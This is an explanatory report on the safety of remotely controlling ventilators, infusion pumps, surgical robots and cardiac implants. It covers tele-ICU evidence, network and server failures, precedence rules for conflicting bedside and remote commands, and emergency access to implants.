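The developers demonstrated several such systems with simulated patients in December 2021. In one scenario, a patient in California receives morphine and stops breathing. The nurse notices the falling oxygen level and calls for help, and a doctor in Massachusetts switches the ventilator to a mode that delivers every breath. In another, a patient's oxygen level is low, so a remote doctor raises the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. The extra pressure makes the patient's blood pressure drop, so the doctor also increases a norepinephrine infusion.

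The second scenario is a good argument for connecting devices, because a doctor who could see only the ventilator would have missed the harm. The scenario also assumes a nurse at the bedside and a working monitor. As of October 2023, the NKV-550 and DocBox combination was still a research demonstration without FDA clearance, according to the MGH MD PnP Program's *Remote control safety and performance testing* (2023).

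In a preliminary usability test, 15 respiratory therapists each did 19 tasks on a ventilator on the other side of the United States. They completed all 285 tasks without an observed error. But tasks done by the same person are not independent, and even with no errors among 15 people, the true share of people who would make one could be as high as 18%. The network also worked perfectly throughout the test, which is unlikely in a disaster.

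### Does remote intensive care save lives?

The best evidence on outcomes comes from remote intensive care, where specialists monitor patients in other units by video and data link. About 15% of intensive care beds in the United States have this service. The studies mostly cover people directing other people, so they are only indirect evidence about autonomous devices, but some record how much authority the remote doctors had.

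*Decision-Making Authority During Tele-ICU Care Reduces Mortality and Length of Stay* (Kalvelage, Rademacher and colleagues, 2021) pooled 20 studies with 477,637 patients and grouped them by whether the remote team could make decisions or only advise. When the team could make decisions, the risk of dying in intensive care was 18% lower than with standard care (risk ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.94). When it could only advise, remote care had no advantage, and patients stayed in intensive care about a third of a day longer.

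This evidence for giving the centre power to act is weaker than it looks, because it comes from comparing different hospitals. Those that give outsiders authority may be the ones with no specialist of their own at night, where any expert help would do the most good. Many of the underlying studies also compared a unit before and after remote care began, so the measured benefit includes anything else that improved in the meantime.

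In a well-known before-and-after study by Lilly and colleagues, the remote team could itself enter orders for managing life-support devices. Deaths in intensive care fell from 10.7% to 8.6% of patients, and the average stay there fell from 6.4 to 4.5 days, according to *JAMA*, a HealthExec news report on the study. But staff also followed good practice more often after the change, which may explain some of the improvement and doesn't require anyone to control a ventilator remotely.

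*Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes*, a smaller study of 2,823 patients, shows why deaths in intensive care can be a misleading measure. Deaths in intensive care fell from 7.9% to 3.8% of patients, but deaths in the hospital as a whole fell only from 8.8% to 6.9%, which was not statistically significant. By subtraction, deaths after leaving intensive care rose from 0.9% to 3.1%, so some patients may have died on another ward instead of in intensive care.

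*Managed Critical Care* (2023) is unusual in recording how much authority the remote team had over each patient's care. At many US hospitals, the bedside doctor assigned each patient to one of three levels. At the first, the remote team could act only in an emergency; at the second, it could also apply agreed best practices; at the third, it had full authority to intervene. Of 82,049 patients, 69,922 stayed at one level throughout. The adjusted odds of death were 25% higher for patients at the upper two levels than for those at the emergency-only level.

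Remote authority probably did not cause those deaths. Bedside doctors seem to have given the remote team more power over patients who were getting worse, and a severity score from the first day in intensive care would not capture a later decline. The study therefore cannot show whether the authority helped or harmed patients, but it does show that hospitals can set remote authority for each patient and that staff are willing to grant it when a patient is deteriorating.

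Long experience with a service may matter too. Nabian, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonged Tele-Critical Care Utilization Is Associated With Improved ICU Outcomes*, examined 193,367 stays at 35 US veterans' hospitals. Once a hospital had used remote care for more than five years, its death rate relative to the predicted rate was 18% lower than in the earlier years (p = 0.04). But they tried every cut-off from one to seven years, and the overall trend was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The data end in 2019, so only hospitals that joined early could pass five years, and those may have been the most enthusiastic about remote care.

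### What the randomised trials found

Random allocation avoids many of these problems. In *Telemedicine in adult intensive care*, Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues (2025) found three randomised trials, all of which allocated whole intensive care units. The two German trials used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit eventually switched to remote care at a randomly assigned time. The percentages below are unadjusted, but the reviewers adjusted the risk ratios for the grouping of patients within units.

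| Trial | Patients | Deaths in intensive care, remote care | Deaths in intensive care, usual care | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx, Germany, 2022 | 4,453 | 9.8% | 4.2% | 2.29 (1.51–3.48) |
| Spies, Germany, 2023 | 1,462 | 9.9% | 10.9% | 0.89 (0.54–1.46) |
| Pereira, Brazil, 2024 | 15,230 | 34.3% | 31.4% | 1.09 (0.94–1.26) |

The alarming result in the first row is probably an artefact, because staff preferred to use the remote service for their sickest patients. After adjustment for hospital, age and severity, the odds ratio was 1.28, with an interval that included 1 (no difference). Pscheidl and colleagues rated the certainty of the mortality evidence from all three trials as very low.

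The Brazilian trial, TELESCOPE, is the most informative. It randomly assigned 30 units to usual care or to a remote specialist who led a daily round and a monthly meeting to review the unit's performance. The average stay was 8.1 days with the remote service and 7.1 without it, which was not a significant difference. ISGlobal, a research institute involved in the trial, notes that the pandemic may have strained the units, but it is unclear why that would have affected one group more than the other.

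A daily round is a weak test of emergency control, since a specialist who appears once a day can do little about an alarm between rounds. *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* (dos Santos, Chaves and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger successor trial in 25 Brazilian units, which adds nursing, physiotherapy and pharmacy support but does not give the team more power. The trial was due to run until January 2026, and the plan, published in October 2026, contains no results.

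No controlled study in the review by Pscheidl and colleagues compared one form of remote care with another, so no randomised trial has directly tested how much authority to give the centre. Remote staff both advised and made treatment decisions in 12 of the 26 studies, only advised in seven, and only made decisions in one. The other six either did not report this or had special arrangements.

The evidence leaves an even larger gap for autonomous devices. These studies counted deaths and days in intensive care, and in most programmes a nurse presumably adjusted the pump on the remote team's instructions. The results can't be used to estimate how often a remote operator would correctly take over from a closed-loop device, or how often they would adjust the wrong thing. A useful trial would give some units a remote team that could only watch and advise, give others a team that could also suspend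 automatic control, and time the takeovers in both.

### Losing the server or the network

On January 18, 2026, the central monitoring system in a heart intensive care unit lost its connection to the server twice, at about 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) reports that staff discovered this only at 4 p.m., when they tried to review the recordings. A trained user followed the restart instructions, but the command did nothing and the screen froze, so the IT department had to restart the main computer.

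Nobody identified any harm to a patient, although the missing data made that hard to judge. The system had no alert for a lost connection. The gap went unnoticed for hours, which suggests that either nobody was relying on the central display from minute to minute or a disconnected display looked much like one with nothing to report. Jabin recommends automatic alerts, tested recovery procedures and a backup. A watchdog timer like the one that protects a pump when its controller stops communicating could provide the alert.

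The effect of such a failure on an autonomous device depends on where the device's control algorithm runs. If it runs on the bedside device, a lost connection removes only the outside help. If it runs on the server, treatment depends on the connection, and every pump has to go into fallback mode when the connection breaks. Hospitals therefore have good reason to keep the control loop at the bedside, even if specialists elsewhere can adjust its target.

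A poor connection can be more dangerous than none, because the operator may keep trusting it. Zhang, Aroulmozhi and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability and Safety Testing of a Ventilator Remote Control System*, deliberately degraded the network between the NKV-550 and its remote web page. They judged the system unsafe once the delay exceeded 500 milliseconds, the variation in delay exceeded 100 milliseconds, more than 1% of the data went missing, or the capacity fell below 12 megabits a second. An ordinary hospital network should manage this easily. A field hospital on a high-orbit satellite link, which adds about a quarter of a second in each direction, would have little margin. (Remote surgery usually needs a much faster response.)

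### Old data, the wrong patient and no view of the bed

In those tests, the breathing curves on the remote screen froze, fell out of step with each other and sometimes moved backwards. A doctor who raises the ventilator's pressure and sees no change on a frozen curve may raise it again, and both increases then reach the patient. The screen should show how old the data are and display a new setting only after the ventilator has confirmed it. The system could also refuse any command that depends on a reading older than a set limit.

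Zhang and colleagues also sent the ventilator faulty commands. It ignored commands to change settings that did not exist, but when a value was out of range, it used the nearest allowed value. When they requested breaths of 4,000 millilitres, it set them to its maximum of 3,000. An adult on a ventilator typically receives about 400 or 500, so a doctor who typed an extra zero could get a setting several times too large. Other limits, such as a cap on pressure, might still protect the lungs. Rejecting the command, as an infusion pump does at a hard limit, would be safer. The researchers say the ventilator's handling of out-of-range values needs more study.

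A correct command can also reach the wrong patient's device. Suppose two patients swap rooms during a surge, but their ventilators stay where they are and the central system still links each machine to its former patient. A remote doctor who tries to increase one patient's oxygen would then increase the other's instead. Zhang lists mistaken links between patient, device and remote application as a risk but gives no case. Documented cases are hard to find, perhaps because so few hospitals allow remote commands. Doctors sometimes enter orders in the wrong patient's electronic record, so similar mistakes probably happen with remote control. A simple safeguard would be to make the chosen device flash and have someone at the bedside, if anyone is there, confirm the patient's name.

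Even with the right patient and current data, the operator may not be able to see the bed. In June 2020, ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, warned that staff might not hear ventilator alarms through the closed doors of isolation rooms, and that noise from pumps in the corridor could drown them out. ECRI's *Remote Operation of Medical Devices Designed for Bedside Use Introduces Insidious Risks* (2021) is on its list of the year's top ten technology hazards. An operator who receives the alarm on a distant screen still can't reconnect a tube. Some ventilator modes also need different tubing, so changing the mode remotely without someone at the bed could be dangerous.

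A camera helps, and engineers assessed video as a substitute for a direct view before Medtronic's system went into use. But a camera aimed at the patient's face won't show a leaking line under the blanket. It also uses the same network as everything else, so if the network slows, the operator may lose the readings and the picture together.

### One operator with too many patients

A central station saves staff only if each person there covers more patients than they could at the bedside. During the pandemic, the University of Pennsylvania ran a round-the-clock remote respiratory therapy service for five hospitals with 320 critical care beds, according to *The Rapid Implementation of Ad Hoc Tele-Critical Care Respiratory Therapy (eRT) Service* (2022). Yale New Haven Health had too few staff to do the same. Its therapist watched the central ventilator display only from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., according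 to Healthcare IT News' *Yale New Haven Health rapidly deploys remote monitoring for ventilator patients*. Nobody watched the display for the other 15 hours, including the night, when wards usually have the fewest staff.

Suppose one operator covers 100 ventilators, each ventilator needs attention every five hours on average, and each request takes two minutes. That makes 20 requests an hour and keeps the operator busy for 40 minutes of it, which sounds comfortable. By a standard formula for queues with random arrivals and varying service times,

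average wait = (share of time busy) ÷ (requests the operator could handle per hour − requests arriving per hour)

The operator could handle 30 requests an hour, so the average wait is 0.67 ÷ 10 hours, or four minutes. If a surge raises requests by 40%, from 20 to 28 an hour, the average wait becomes 0.93 ÷ 2 hours, or 28 minutes. A station that copes well on ordinary days can fail under a modest increase in requests. The operator's average workload is a poor warning sign because it still leaves a few free minutes each hour.

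Sorting requests by urgency would protect the worst cases if the system could recognise them. More computing power would not help much. *Turning any bed into an intensive care unit*, for example, describes a prototype ventilator whose central service could handle up to 200 devices at once, but that number refers to data traffic, not how many devices a person can supervise.

### One fault in every machine

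On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. The hospital group Mass General Brigham cancelled its non-urgent procedures and appointments for the day.

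Bedside pumps and ventilators mostly do not run on Windows, so they would generally have kept working through such an outage, but their remote controls might have failed. Bruen's staff could access any of their 40 ventilators from any authorised Windows computer on the hospital network, so one bad update could have disabled all of those computers at once.

Smaller updates can do similar damage that is harder to notice. AdvaMed's *Remote Device Operations*, a guide from an American device industry association, warns that security updates may reset settings. It adds that technicians may disconnect remote control to service imaging equipment and may not be qualified to restore it. If nobody tests the connection afterwards, the hospital may not discover the problem until an emergency.

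Ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays, can disable central systems for much longer. In May 2025, an attack on Kettering Health, a group of 14 medical centres in Ohio, forced it to cancel planned procedures and disrupted its telephones. The group took about two weeks to restore the main parts of its electronic records. A remote team relying on those records and telephones would have lost its patient information and its usual way of reaching the ward.

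The loss of a shared service can contribute to a death even if no device fails. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that ran laboratory tests for several London hospitals. The trust that runs King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in a patient's death.

An intruder who controls a central server could also send commands, not just block them. In 2022, the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in the server that directed Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicines and supplies around hospitals. An attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the robots. Aethon fixed the flaws, and there was no known attack. A delivery robot has a simple safe state, because it can usually stop in a corridor without hurting anyone. A similar attack on infusion pumps would be far more dangerous.

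### Why central faults are different

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause disables many parts at once. Suppose a hospital has 100 closed-loop pumps and enough staff to take over 20 of them in time. In the first case, each pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day, independently of the others. In the second, the pumps never fail by themselves, but a central fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of disabling all 100.

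| | Independent bedside faults | One central fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average pump failures a year | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Days with at least one failure | About 35 a year | About one every 2.7 years |
| Most failures on one day in a typical decade | 2 or 3 | 100 |
| Patients nobody reaches in time | Practically none | 80 each time, or about 29 a year on average |

The average number of failures is the same, but staff can deal with nearly all of the independent ones. The central system would also look better most of the time, because years could pass without an incident. Making the server ten times more reliable would reduce the average number of unreached patients to about three a year, but each server failure would still leave just as many patients unreached at once.

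Bedside devices are not fully independent either. A hundred pumps of the same model share their software and perhaps a faulty batch of sensors. Keeping control at the bed removes the central server as a common cause of failure, but pumps can still fail together because of their software or sensors.

A backup server is the obvious remedy, and it helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. If two servers each fail on one day in 1,000 and do so independently, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. But suppose 5% of failures have a cause that hits both, such as the same bad update. The chance that both fail on a given day is then roughly

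0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

or about once in 20,000 days, some 50 times as often. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared causes. A third identical server would barely reduce it, whereas a backup with different software, or a nurse with a written record of each patient's settings, might reduce it a lot.

Hospitals can also limit how far one mistake spreads. They could install an update on five pumps and watch them for a few days before sending it to the other 95. That would catch a fault that appears quickly, as CrowdStrike's did, but could miss one that appears only in an unusual patient. An urgent command to put dangerous pumps into fallback mode shouldn't wait that long. It would make sense to let the centre send this command quickly, in batches the staff can handle, and to make every other fleet command slow. The pumps would still need to check that the command was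 genuine, because an intruder who could put all 100 into fallback mode would leave the staff with 80 more patients than they could reach.

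## Deciding between bedside and central commands

A pump that accepts commands from both the bedside and a central station can receive conflicting ones. For example, a nurse might set one rate, and a doctor in another building might set a different one a few seconds later. The pump can run at only one rate, even though both people may be acting sensibly on what they can see.

The locus of control is the place or person whose commands the device is obeying at a given moment. On an ordinary pump, it is always the front panel. Once a manufacturer adds a remote screen, control can shift between the two, and people at either end may be wrong about which one the device is obeying. Zhang warns that a device controlled from several places at once may behave unpredictably and confuse its operators. The usual remedy is a precedence rule, which sets in advance which command the device obeys when two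 conflict.

### What AAMI requires and leaves open

CR511, AAMI's consensus report on remote control, uses the term "locus of control" without defining it, but requires a way to prevent or resolve conflicting commands. The manufacturer must analyse and disclose the conditions under which control passes from one place to another. Connecting or disconnecting the remote control must not interfere with the bedside device. When a remote screen first communicates with a device, there must be a way to confirm that the screen has authority to control it.

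Two other measures are only recommendations. Both screens should show who is in control, and the log should show whether each command was local or remote. AAMI explains that changing the bedside screen might take more time than a pandemic allows. Making the display optional was reasonable in 2020, but without it, a nurse who sets a rate and sees it change back cannot tell whether the pump is faulty or someone else is adjusting it.

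AAMI requires all the screens to show the time from a common clock. This matters for investigations because, if two clocks differed by ten seconds, commands sent four seconds apart could appear in the log in the wrong order.

CR511 does not specify whether the bedside or the remote station has priority. A note lists this among the questions for designers to consider, along with when to lock out the remote screen and which functions to disable there. Two manufacturers could therefore adopt opposite rules and both comply with CR511, and a nurse could use both devices in one shift.

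No later standard seems to have settled the matter. AAMI reaffirmed CR511 in 2022. In 2023, Goldman reported that an AAMI working group was developing a full standard on remote control. Zhang still cited that standard as a draft in May 2024, and AAMI does not appear to have published it since. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, has a draft standard for external control of networked medical devices, and its standards committee recommended in October 2025 giving the project until the end of 2027. HL7 and IHE's *Service-oriented Device Point-of-care Interoperability (SDPi)* (2026), a trial specification from two bodies that standardise health data exchange, includes a part on external control but still treats the IEEE standard as incomplete.

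### Two instructions over Überlingen

Aviation once had a similar gap. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the airliner's crew to descend. Moments later, the airliner's collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb, while the cargo jet's system instructed its crew to descend. The airliner's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

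The controller could not see what the onboard collision-avoidance systems had advised, and the written rules were not clear enough about which instructions took priority. International rules now require pilots to follow the onboard system even when a controller contradicts it. This gives priority to the source with more current information. It also lets each crew rely on the other to comply, which is necessary because the two aircraft's systems coordinate their instructions.

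A precedence rule is harder to choose for an infusion pump than for the collision-avoidance system, which deals with one danger and nearly always has the best information about it. With a pump, sometimes the nurse knows more and sometimes the remote doctor does.

### Five rules for one infusion

Suppose a patient with septic shock is receiving norepinephrine at 8 micrograms a minute, and the mean arterial pressure is 65 mmHg. While turning the patient, staff leave the pressure sensor 20 cm above the heart. The displayed pressure drops to 50 although the true pressure is still 65, so the controller raises the rate to 10. The nurse notices that the sensor is too high, suspends automatic control and sets the rate back to 8. Four seconds later, a remote doctor who can see only the displayed pressure sets the rate to 14.

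The same two commands could also arise when the doctor is right. For example, the sensor is level and the pressure really has fallen to 50, but a nurse from another ward wrongly blames the sensor.

| Precedence rule | Sensor misplaced, nurse right | Pressure really low, doctor right |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside wins | 8, correct | 8, too low |
| Central wins | 14, too high | 14, reasonable |
| Latest command wins | 14, too high | 14, reasonable |
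| One holder at a time | 8 if the nurse holds control, 14 if the doctor does | The same |
| Safer command wins | Depends on which rate the designer ranked as safer | The same |

No rule gets both cases right except by luck. The choice between bedside and central commands therefore depends on which is more often right when they conflict, and on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that leaving the rate at 8 when the pressure is actually low does three times as much harm as wrongly raising it to 14. On harm alone, the bedside command should take priority only if the nurse is right in more than 75% of conflicts.

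Another reason to favour the bedside is that wrongly obeying it is easier to correct than wrongly obeying the centre. If the bedside wins, the doctor can still telephone and argue, but if the centre wins, the nurse may have no way to lower the rate except to clamp the tube or disconnect the pump, which stops the drug altogether. Meanwhile, the doctor may keep raising the dose until the display reads 65, by which time the true pressure is 80.

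"Latest command wins" is the easiest rule to build, and it may be what a device does if nobody has planned for conflicting commands. Under this rule, two clinicians who disagree can keep reversing each other's changes. The nurse resets the rate to 8, the doctor sets it to 14 again, and because norepinephrine takes minutes to work, neither sees a result that might settle the disagreement. A slow network can also deliver an older command last. If nobody has suspended automatic control, a controller that calculates a new rate every ten seconds will soon override them both.

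One improvement is for each command to include the rate its sender was looking at. The doctor's command then becomes "change from 10 to 14". Since the nurse has already changed the rate to 8, the pump rejects the command and shows the doctor the new rate and who set it. The rejection gives the doctor and nurse a reason to talk before the dose changes again, though it doesn't establish who is right.

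Allowing only one holder of control at a time prevents competing commands. The NKV-550 ventilator works this way with its cabled second screen. According to Zhang, each of the two panels can enable and disable the other to avoid competing control. Pilots sharing an aircraft transfer control aloud. One says "you have control" and the other replies "I have control". For a pump, one user could request control on one screen and another could accept on the other, after which both screens would show the new holder's name.

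Explicit handover can be too slow in an emergency. In the earlier example of a deteriorating patient on norepinephrine, the nurse's takeover took effect with 15 seconds to spare, so a 20-second handover would have made it too late. There may also be nobody to accept the request if whoever holds control has left the screen.

"Safer command wins" works well when one command is clearly safer. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAssist*, describe a humanoid robot that fetches supplies and hands them to a surgeon in simulated operations. A supervising program stops the robot if it detects abnormal force, excessive joint speed or persistent shaking. The stop outranks the programs for walking and handing over objects, and it stays on by this rule:

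stopped now = fault now OR (stopped a moment ago AND no release signal)

Someone outside the system therefore has to release the robot, and the release has no effect while the fault continues. The rule settles conflicts between layers of software, but a designer could also apply it to conflicts between people. It suits a robot carrying gauze because stopping is nearly always safe. It would also suit many opioid infusions, where the lower of two rates is usually safer. With norepinephrine, the safer rate depends on the patient's true blood pressure, which the nurse and the doctor disagree about.

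All five rules also fail to cover conflicts that involve more than one device. In a demonstration Goldman described, a remote doctor treated a simulated casualty's low blood pressure by reducing the sedative and lowering the ventilator pressure. If a bedside medic had raised a norepinephrine infusion at the same moment, no device would have received contradictory commands, but the combined effect could have been far too strong. People have to prevent such conflicts by talking to each other or using a shared display of recent changes to every device.

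For a pump like the one in the example, the best compromise is probably to let only one person control it at a time, and to let someone at the bedside take control immediately. The remote doctor would need the nurse's agreement to take it back, unless nobody at the bedside responded within a set time. This would still give the wrong result when the nurse is mistaken, so the pump should also show the nurse any command it rejected. A message such as "remote doctor requested 14, pressure 50" might prompt the nurse to recheck the sensor.

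### When the connection drops

Suppose the doctor has control and sets the rate to 14, and then the link between the central station and the pump fails.

| Precedence rule | Effect of losing the link | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside wins | The nurse can set any rate | If nobody is in the room, the rate stays at 14 |
| Central wins | The doctor's last command still has priority | The nurse is locked out unless that priority expires |
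| Latest command wins | The nurse's next command takes effect | A delayed remote command may arrive later and replace it |
| One holder at a time | The absent doctor still holds control | The nurse has to wait for the doctor's hold to expire |
| Safer command wins | The pump compares the nurse's commands with the doctor's last one | If the doctor's last command ranks as safer, the nurse cannot change the rate |

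Making remote control expire would solve most of these problems. A watchdog timer in the pump could end remote control after, for example, five seconds without a message from the remote station. If the limit is too short, control will jump back and forth on a poor network, and if it is too long, the nurse will be locked out when the patient needs help. Five seconds is short compared with the minutes norepinephrine takes to wear off, but it would be far too long for a surgical robot cutting tissue.

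When the link returns, control should stay at the bedside until someone hands it back. The pump should discard any remote commands that were waiting in the network, because the doctor sent them before the nurse took over. If the link fails while no staff are in the room, no precedence rule can help, and the patient depends on the automatic controller or, if that has also failed, on the pump's fallback mode.

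AAMI recommends that staff be able to control critical settings from both the bedside and the remote screen, so that an authorised person can take over when necessary. This matters most when a connection fails, because a nurse at the bedside could not take over a function that the hospital had moved entirely to the remote screen.

### Handover in remote surgery

Remote surgery requires explicit handover, because two surgeons can't safely steer the same instrument at once. The operating surgeon may be at a console in another country, while an anaesthetist and nurses stay with the patient, usually with a second surgeon who can take over. The second surgeon may have another console, or may have to detach the robot and operate by hand.

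Remote surgery dates back to at least 2001, when surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, with a delay of about 155 milliseconds. In June 2025, Vipul Patel, a urologist in Florida, removed the prostate of a patient in Angola, about 11,000 km away, in an FDA-authorised trial. Members of his team were in the operating room in Angola in case the connection failed.

The best evidence so far is a Chinese randomised trial that the *BMJ* published in January 2026. It assigned 72 patients who needed kidney or prostate surgery to a surgeon in the same hospital or one about 1,000 to 2,800 km away. Remote surgery was no less reliable than local surgery, within the trial's margin. The average network delay ranged from about 20 to 48 milliseconds.

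With roughly 36 patients in each group, a group with no failures could still have a true failure rate of about 10%. The trial is also weak evidence about handover, because a local surgeon has little to do when the link works well. A better test would deliberately interrupt the link during simulated operations and measure how quickly the local surgeon regained control of the instruments.

Professional guidance generally treats the local team as essential. The Japan Surgical Society's 2022 guidelines, for example, call for surgeons at the patient's side who can take over if communication fails.

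### How much delay a surgeon can tolerate

Some delay is unavoidable. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal needs at least 28 milliseconds to travel 2,800 km and back, and about 110 milliseconds for a round trip between Florida and Angola. Indirect cable routes, network equipment and video processing add to the delay.

The instrument keeps moving during the delay, and the surgeon can't yet see the result. The table shows how far the instrument would travel at 20 mm a second, a moderate speed.

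| Situation | Delay, there and back | Distance moved unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese trial | 20 to 48 milliseconds | 0.4 to 1 mm |
| New York to Strasbourg, 2001 | 155 milliseconds | 3 mm |
| High-orbit satellite link | About 500 milliseconds | 10 mm |

A movement of 1 mm rarely matters in open space, but 10 mm could take a blade through an artery. In a 2014 simulator experiment with 16 medical students, Xu and colleagues found that delays up to about 200 milliseconds had little effect, but performance worsened steadily from about 300 milliseconds, and the tasks became very difficult at 800 or more. Experienced surgeons may cope better than students, but the simulator also carried no risk of a patient bleeding to death.

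Surgeons can compensate for a steady delay by making a small movement, waiting to see the result, and moving again. A varying delay is harder to manage because the surgeon doesn't know how long to wait. The two teams should agree before the operation on limits for the delay and its variation. If the delay rose above 200 milliseconds, for example, the remote surgeon could stop cutting and move the instruments away from delicate tissue. If it stayed above that limit for 30 seconds, the local surgeon could take over.

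If the link is lost completely, the robot would normally hold its arms still. There is no time to exchange requests and acceptances, and the remote surgeon can no longer give permission, so the local surgeon must be able to take control without it. When the link returns, the remote console should not regain control automatically, because the remote surgeon's hands may have moved and the robot could jerk if it began following them again.

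Keeping the robot still gives people time to decide only if the patient is stable. If a cut vessel is losing 200 millilitres of blood a minute, and the local surgeon needs three minutes to detach the robot and reach the vessel, the patient loses 600 millilitres, more than a tenth of an adult's blood. Using a second console would be quicker if the surgeon could control the bleeding with the robot.

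The need for a local surgeon limits how much remote surgery can help places that have none. One way around this is to require less of the person standing by. A general surgeon who cannot remove a prostate may still be able to stop bleeding, close the wound and keep the patient safe for transfer. Specialists could then operate in more hospitals, though some operations would be left unfinished.

### A phase in which nobody may steer

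Another approach is to vary who can do what during a procedure. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, an experimental robot at the University of York. Its two arms support people who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions a breast X-ray requires. The radiographer cannot hold patients in place because of the radiation, but can adjust the arms slightly by remote control before taking each image.

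The team worked with radiographers, patient representatives and robotics engineers to map the procedure. For each step, they considered what would happen if an action was missing, unwanted, early, late or had the wrong value. They then looked for ways the radiographer or patient might act unsafely, such as taking the X-ray before the patient was steady. Many hazards came from bad timing or misunderstanding what the robot was doing, even though every component was working.

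In the revised design, remote control is off during the X-ray exposure. At other times, it works only when the system has confirmed that the patient is ready and in a valid position. The exposure stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. At each stage, the system must also show whether it or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next.

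The radiographer and the patient must both be able to pause or stop the robot in every phase, regardless of what is on the screen. During the exposure, when any movement would be harmful, nobody can steer the robot, so there is no need to decide whose steering command should take priority. An infusion pump could use a similar rule while a nurse is changing the syringe, rejecting remote changes to the rate but still allowing the doctor to send an urgent message.

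These requirements are for a prototype and are based on a model of the procedure and expert judgement. Nobody has yet tested them in a clinic. "Remote" here means a radiographer attending to one patient, not a central station with many patients.

Two of the requirements could cause trouble in an emergency. Manual overrides must not bypass the safety constraints, so if the system wrongly judged a patient's posture to be invalid, the radiographer could stop the arms but might be unable to steer them away. After a fault or interruption, the arms must also move to a low-force position and loosen their hold before anyone intervenes. That would help a trapped patient, but a patient held upright by the arms might slump, and the radiographer, who has to keep clear of the radiation, might be too far away to catch them.

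## Emergency access for clinicians the device does not recognise

An unconscious driver arrives at an emergency department after a crash. The defibrillator in the driver's chest keeps delivering shocks, although the monitor shows a normal heartbeat. The crash has probably damaged the wire between the device and the heart, so the device registers electrical noise as a dangerous rhythm. A needless shock can set off a dangerous rhythm, so the team wants to stop the device quickly. They have no password and no programmer, the computer that clinicians use to read and adjust an implant. The driver isn't carrying a device card, so the team doesn't know the make or model.

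A precedence rule does not help here because it only ranks people who already have access to the device, and nobody in the room has access.

### Why security can lock out rescuers

Many implants exchange data by radio, so a stranger nearby could in principle send commands to one. Restricting an implant to commands from people and equipment it can verify would protect against this, but could also block a doctor in an emergency department the patient has never visited.

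*A Secure Proxy-based Access Control Scheme for Implantable Medical Devices* (2018) states that any qualified clinician, including one who has never met the patient, should be able to access the implant in an emergency without the patient's help or an internet connection. The implant therefore cannot rely on advance registration, the patient's word or an online check of credentials, which are usual ways of telling a rescuer from an attacker.

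*IMDfence* (Siddiqi, Doerr and Strydis, 2020) points out that dropping all security in an emergency isn't a solution, because an attacker could fake an emergency. It also says that commercial implants had no true emergency access. One obstacle is that manufacturers have not agreed on a common programmer, and an ambulance can't carry one from every company.

### Five ways in

*Balancing Security and Safety* (James, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) sorts emergency access to implants into five kinds, based on what counts as evidence that a person is entitled to act.

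| Route | What it trusts | What it depends on | Speed | How it fails | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical proximity | Anyone close enough | A magnet or short-range reader | Seconds | Accident or misuse, or a model that doesn't respond | The patient |
| Break-glass credentials | Anyone with the code or card | Having it and remembering how to use it | Seconds, if it is to hand | Staff lose or forget it, or a thief steals it | The clinician, through liability |
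| Intermediary device | A phone, programmer or similar device | That device being present, working and compatible | Minutes, if it is there | Usually by refusing access | Mainly the patient |
| Manufacturer | The company's staff or servers | A connection, and knowing which company to call | Minutes to hours | Delay | The patient who waits, and the company |
| Inference from context | Signs of an emergency | Sensors and rules for interpreting them | Possibly immediate | Opens in a false emergency or stays shut in a real one | The patient, with blame hard to trace |

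James and colleagues clearly assign the risks of proximity and of break-glass credentials. They are vaguer about the others, so those entries are partly inferred. The speeds are rough estimates.

### A magnet over a heart implant

Clinicians usually gain proximity access to a heart implant by placing a strong magnet on the skin above it. A sensor in the implant detects the magnet and switches the implant to a preset mode. Özkartal, Demarchi and colleagues (2022) describe the usual effects in *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*. In a defibrillator, the magnet suspends the detection or treatment of fast rhythms, so the shocks stop, but any pacing continues. A pacemaker generally switches to pacing at a fixed rate.

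The driver's team can therefore tape a magnet over the implant within seconds, without knowing the model, and the shocks will probably stop. While the magnet is in place, the implant won't treat a real dangerous rhythm either, so someone has to watch the monitor with an external defibrillator ready. Removing the magnet normally restores the implant's protection.

The response to a magnet varies by manufacturer and partly with timing. In *When the All-Purpose Tool Fails*, Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues (2025) connected 15 defibrillators and eight pacemakers to a heart simulator and applied magnets just after a session with a programmer. The table combines their results with Özkartal and colleagues' review and leaves out many details of individual models.

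| Manufacturer | Defibrillator under a magnet | Pacemaker under a magnet |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott | No shocks, unless a clinician has set it to ignore magnets | Fixed rate after up to five seconds, unless a clinician has turned this off |
| Biotronik | No shocks, but no response for five to seven minutes after a programmer session, and shocks return after eight hours | By default, fixed rate for only ten beats |
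| Boston Scientific | No shocks, unless a clinician has turned this off or set the magnet only to store a recording | Fixed rate, with the same exceptions |
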